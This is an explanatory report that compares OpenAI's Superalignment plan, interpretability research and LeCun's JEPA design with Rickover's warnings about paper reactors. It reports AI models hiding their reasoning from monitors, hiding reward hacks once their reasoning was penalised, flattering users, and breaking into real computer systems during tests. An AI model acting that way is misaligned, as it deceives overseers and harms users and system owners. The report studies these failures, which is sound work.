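People on opposite sides of the debate over AI can each accuse the other of relying on paper designs. In *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of the server maker Oxide, makes this charge against theorists who fear that AI will exterminate humanity. He says their scenarios depend on an AI engineering a weapon, such as a new germ or microscopic robots, through intelligence alone. He once read a whole book about such robots before realising that nobody had built any.

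Cantrill's evidence comes from Oxide's own machines. One processor kept resetting itself after 1.25 seconds, although its power supply looked perfect. After weeks of desperate experiments, the engineers found that the voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but not sending the message that confirmed it. A network card worked properly only after they reset it twice, a quirk that had stayed hidden because ordinary computers did this automatically. Cantrill says that solving such problems took teamwork, resilience and curiosity as well as intelligence.

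These faults closely resemble Rickover's trivial-looking items, and they are good evidence that nobody can design a computer by thought alone. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do, because Oxide's engineers found the faults by measuring, guessing and trying again, and an AI with access to the hardware could do the same. AI systems have also become much better at long debugging jobs since Cantrill spoke in October 2023. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Liron (2025) rejects outright Cantrill's claim that physical engineering is too complex for AI to do better than human teams.

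Cal Newport, a computer scientist, makes the same kind of criticism of both theorists and laboratories. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he warns readers not to mistake the theorists' conviction for correctness and prefers the forecasts of people with engineering experience. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and are many inventions away from it. Unlike the first claim, which is about what the laboratories know now, the second is a forecast, and the later history of water-cooled fuel gives little reason to trust such forecasts.

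Byrnes criticises the laboratories for a different reason. He expects somebody to build AGI, and thinks the companies lack the ability, the culture, the time and mostly even the wish to engineer it safely. He cites *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which lists what such a project would need, including tight security and somebody with a deep understanding of alignment. Newport considers the machine itself academic, which is a reason to worry less about it, while Byrnes considers the plan for keeping it safe academic, which is a reason to worry more. The machine and its safety plan are harder to separate with reactors, because a reactor that its operators cannot control is not a working reactor. An AI system can be useful and profitable even if its developers do not know how it will behave in new situations.

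A company with a sound safety plan would still have practical details to settle. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), a follow-up to the LessWrong post on high-reliability organisations, supposes that developers have a technically workable way to use weaker AI to help align stronger AI. The writer asks whether a company that speeds up its research now could pause later without a plan for stopping that its staff understand and accept, and whether employees would follow the safety procedures. People at AI laboratories disagreed with the writer on many of these points.

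In Rickover's terms, the AI laboratories are practical builders of today's models but academic designers of anything superhuman, so their experience gives them only some authority on superhuman AI. Theorists who have built nothing have less experience to draw on, but those who warn of danger are not offering a cheap and simple machine, as the academics Rickover objected to were. Some builders also speak out, although Rickover expected practical people to keep quiet. Newport wrote his essay on the "fairy tale" in reply to Anthropic employees who had warned publicly that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

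## Three AI designs on paper and in practice

OpenAI's plan for aligning superhuman AI, Anthropic's attempt to explain neural networks completely, and Yann LeCun's blueprint for a machine that plans were all proposals for things nobody had yet built. The comparison with Rickover's reactors is this report's own. The people behind the proposals do not cite him, and neither they nor the critics mentioned below make the comparison.

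### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to find out how to make AI systems follow human intentions even when they are much smarter than people. The company admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no solution. Its existing methods relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, and people would not be able to judge a system much smarter than themselves.

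OpenAI proposed to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then use enormous computing power to have it do the rest of the work. Aligning this first AI researcher would take three stages. In training, other AI systems would help people grade work too hard for them to grade alone, and the team would study how models generalize from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. To validate the result, automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years.

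This was an academic design, but OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious, said it might fail, and counted the job as done only if the evidence convinced other researchers. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, sums up the plan as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. The word "trustworthy" stands for about as much unsolved work as "a simple cladding technique" did in Rickover's example.

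Critics objected to that word. They argued that an AI able to do alignment research could do most other AI research too, so the first step already required OpenAI to align a powerful general system. If each generation of AI then aligned the next, small flaws might be passed on and grow. A team that searches for known kinds of misbehaviour and trains them away may also be left with only the kinds its search cannot find. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how the team would know it was failing, Leike said it would measure progress on each part of the plan and look at how well aligned GPT-5 turned out to be. That would be useful, but a well-behaved GPT-5 would be weak evidence about a far more capable system. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira called for a pause in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

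Nobody found out whether the critics were right, but the team published a stand-in experiment in December 2023. It trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model, at about the level of GPT-3.5, though below its own best. It did much worse at learning which answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

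Five months later, in May 2024, Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

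The promise was also vague, although the percentage had looked like the most solid part of the plan. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with nearly everything in the last year. Like the molten-salt breeder, the automated researcher lost its support before anyone could learn whether it would work, so its end is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about the idea.

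Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Rickover would probably have liked that answer, though it leaves open what to do about systems nobody can test yet.

The four years end in July 2027. Parts of the automated researcher now exist, in that AI does a growing share of building AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some components of the company's AI research, but that humans remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. The trustworthiness is still missing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, judged most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about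 later ones.

### Explaining a neural network completely

The plan relied on tools from interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a network, to look for trouble there. Unlike reactor designers, AI developers don't know what every part of their system is for, because training sets the billions of numbers inside a model and nobody chooses them one by one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a saying he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

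Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to remove this ignorance completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old goal as breaking a network into understandable components and explaining how they work together to produce its behaviour. The plan is simple on paper, like Rickover's paper reactors, but in practice the obvious components, individual neurons, seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

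The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second network instead. By 2025, Anthropic's researchers could trace the steps behind an answer to their satisfaction for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those successful traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

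In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and other problems had become pressing. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

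The newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model. The first copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one moment and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

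Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The tool's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In 2025 Amodei set 2027 as the target for interpretability that could reliably detect most of a model's problems.

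Google DeepMind's team had made much the same change a year earlier, as Lewis Smith and seven colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in the tests hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the suspicion with a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity, then watched how it behaved. They did not need to understand the rest of the network.

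Some critics think the original goal was never coherent. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want an explanation of an enormous model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that no such explanation may exist. This is a stronger objection than any of Rickover's, since better engineering would not resolve it.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the critics and the teams that changed course may have given up too early. Cammarata went back to the old image model whose last layer had almost no understandable neurons. He blames flaws in its architecture and weak tools. In models of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If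 he is right, the field mistook a few fixable details for a law of nature and spent years working around it. Rickover warned about people who dismiss difficulties as mere technical details, but in this case technical details would have caused the difficulty.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and readable neurons do not yet fully explain what a network does with them. They are already somewhat useful for detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons with an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained for the purpose.

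### A penalty in the wrong place

A training mistake at Google shows how a small detail can undermine the simpler kind of monitoring, which relies on the model's written reasoning. During training, models sometimes learn to score well without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. Developers call this reward hacking and penalise it. In one small run, which was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

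Open talk of such shortcuts fell by 61%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes less encouraging figures from Google's safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Together, these figures suggest that unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty very probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

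Nobody would mention in a plan which text a grader can see, so this setting is a good match for Rickover's apparently trivial items. But when cladding leaks, radiation in the coolant goes up and the operators know that something is wrong. The fault in Google's case made the warning sign go down while the problem got worse.

### LeCun's planning machine

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in June 2022. He thinks that language models, which learn by predicting the next word, will never understand the physical world or plan well in it. His alternative has six modules. One estimates the state of the world from the machine's sensors. An actor module then proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts where they would lead, and a cost module scores how bad that would be. The actor changes the actions until the score is low,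 then carries out the first one. The machine then uses its sensors to estimate the state of the world again. A short-term memory stores the estimated and predicted states and their scores, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The world model is the central part of the proposal. Much of what a camera records, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is impossible to predict and does not matter. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore learns to predict a summary of the hidden part of a scene, rather than its pixels, from a summary of the visible part. Each summary is a list of numbers.

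This can fail if the network gives every scene the same summary, because its predictions are then perfect but useless. For years researchers prevented this with various tricks. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, proposed replacing them with a single penalty that forces the summaries to spread out.

Meta built JEPAs for images in 2023 and for video in 2024. In June 2025 it released V-JEPA 2, and a version that controls robot arms comes closest to the whole machine:

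| Module | In the 2022 proposal | In the robot version of V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world | A network that learned from over a million hours of internet video |
| World model | Predicts the results of actions | A network that learned from under 62 hours of robot recordings |
| Cost | Built-in drives plus a learned forecast of future costs | Distance from a picture of the goal |
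| Actor | Finds actions with a low cost | A search through many sampled actions |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states | The most recent images only |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules and divides a task into subgoals | None |

The researchers tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a rival world model that generated video needed four minutes. This was a success for a design that had existed only on paper three years earlier, and it supports LeCun's argument for predicting summaries.

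In practice, the robot had to work out from the camera image alone which way its arm would move. It often could not do this if the camera was badly placed, so the researchers tried different positions by hand until one worked. For picking up and placing an object, they also gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps. LeCun's paper had left open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into steps, and in the laboratory people divided it themselves.

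LeCun's case against language models has held up less well than his case for JEPA. He has argued that their mistakes must accumulate. If each word has a small chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error in a thousand words, a thousand-word answer has only a 37% chance of being right. The formula assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake, but models now routinely do both in long chains of reasoning. His other argument, that a four-year-old has taken in a vast amount of information through its eyes and very little through text, is harder to dismiss. But it shows only that text is not the only way to learn, not that text is insufficient.

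Other critics attacked the proposal itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complained in 2022 that it repeated ideas he had published decades earlier. Byrnes objected in 2023 to LeCun's hope that built-in costs would keep such a machine friendly. He argued that nobody knows how to write a cost that reliably measures kindness to people, and that the trainable part of the module might learn the wrong things from whatever the programmers wrote instead.

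LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop world models. His design is now partly practical, because the two modules he described most fully work on simple tasks. The robot lacks the configurator and the learned part of the cost, both of which he left vague.

### The transformer and cheap experiments

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, seems to contradict Rickover. Earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google instead let the network compare every word with every other word at once. The transformer was simpler and quicker to train than its rivals. After training for three and a half days on eight chips, it beat the best previous English-to-German systems by a clear margin.

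The transformer was never an academic design in Rickover's sense, because its inventors had built it before they announced it. Rickover didn't claim that every simple design is unbuilt. The transformer also had trouble with a seemingly trivial detail. Training tended to fail unless engineers increased the size of the learning steps very gradually at the start. In 2020 Ruibin Xiong and colleagues traced this to the position of one operation that rescales the numbers between layers, and found that moving it largely solved the problem. The transformer is also a selective example, because people remember it for succeeding and don't keep track of the equally simple architectures that failed.

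The transformer does show how little time and equipment an AI experiment can take. Rickover's engineers needed years and a section of submarine hull to learn what was wrong with their plans, while Meta trained one of its large image JEPAs in under three days on 16 chips. A researcher can often try an idea within a week and drop it if it fails, so an untested design has less time to gain a reputation. This removes much of the reason for applying Rickover's warning to new architectures.

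A small-scale test helps less with faults that appear only at full size. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, a team using eight chips would wait almost nine months, on average, for its first interruption.

Other faults appear only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users and encouraged some of their bad decisions. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI restored the older version within days, whereas the Navy had to put the Seawolf in a shipyard. Software is easy to test, and it is also easy to repair if somebody notices the fault and the harm can be undone.

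Testing can itself do harm. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and that an outside firm's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. The company blamed both its own security practices and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The same mistake would do more harm with more capable models. A plan like Superalignment also needs a trial on a system more capable than its makers, and Byrnes warns that there may be no second attempt.
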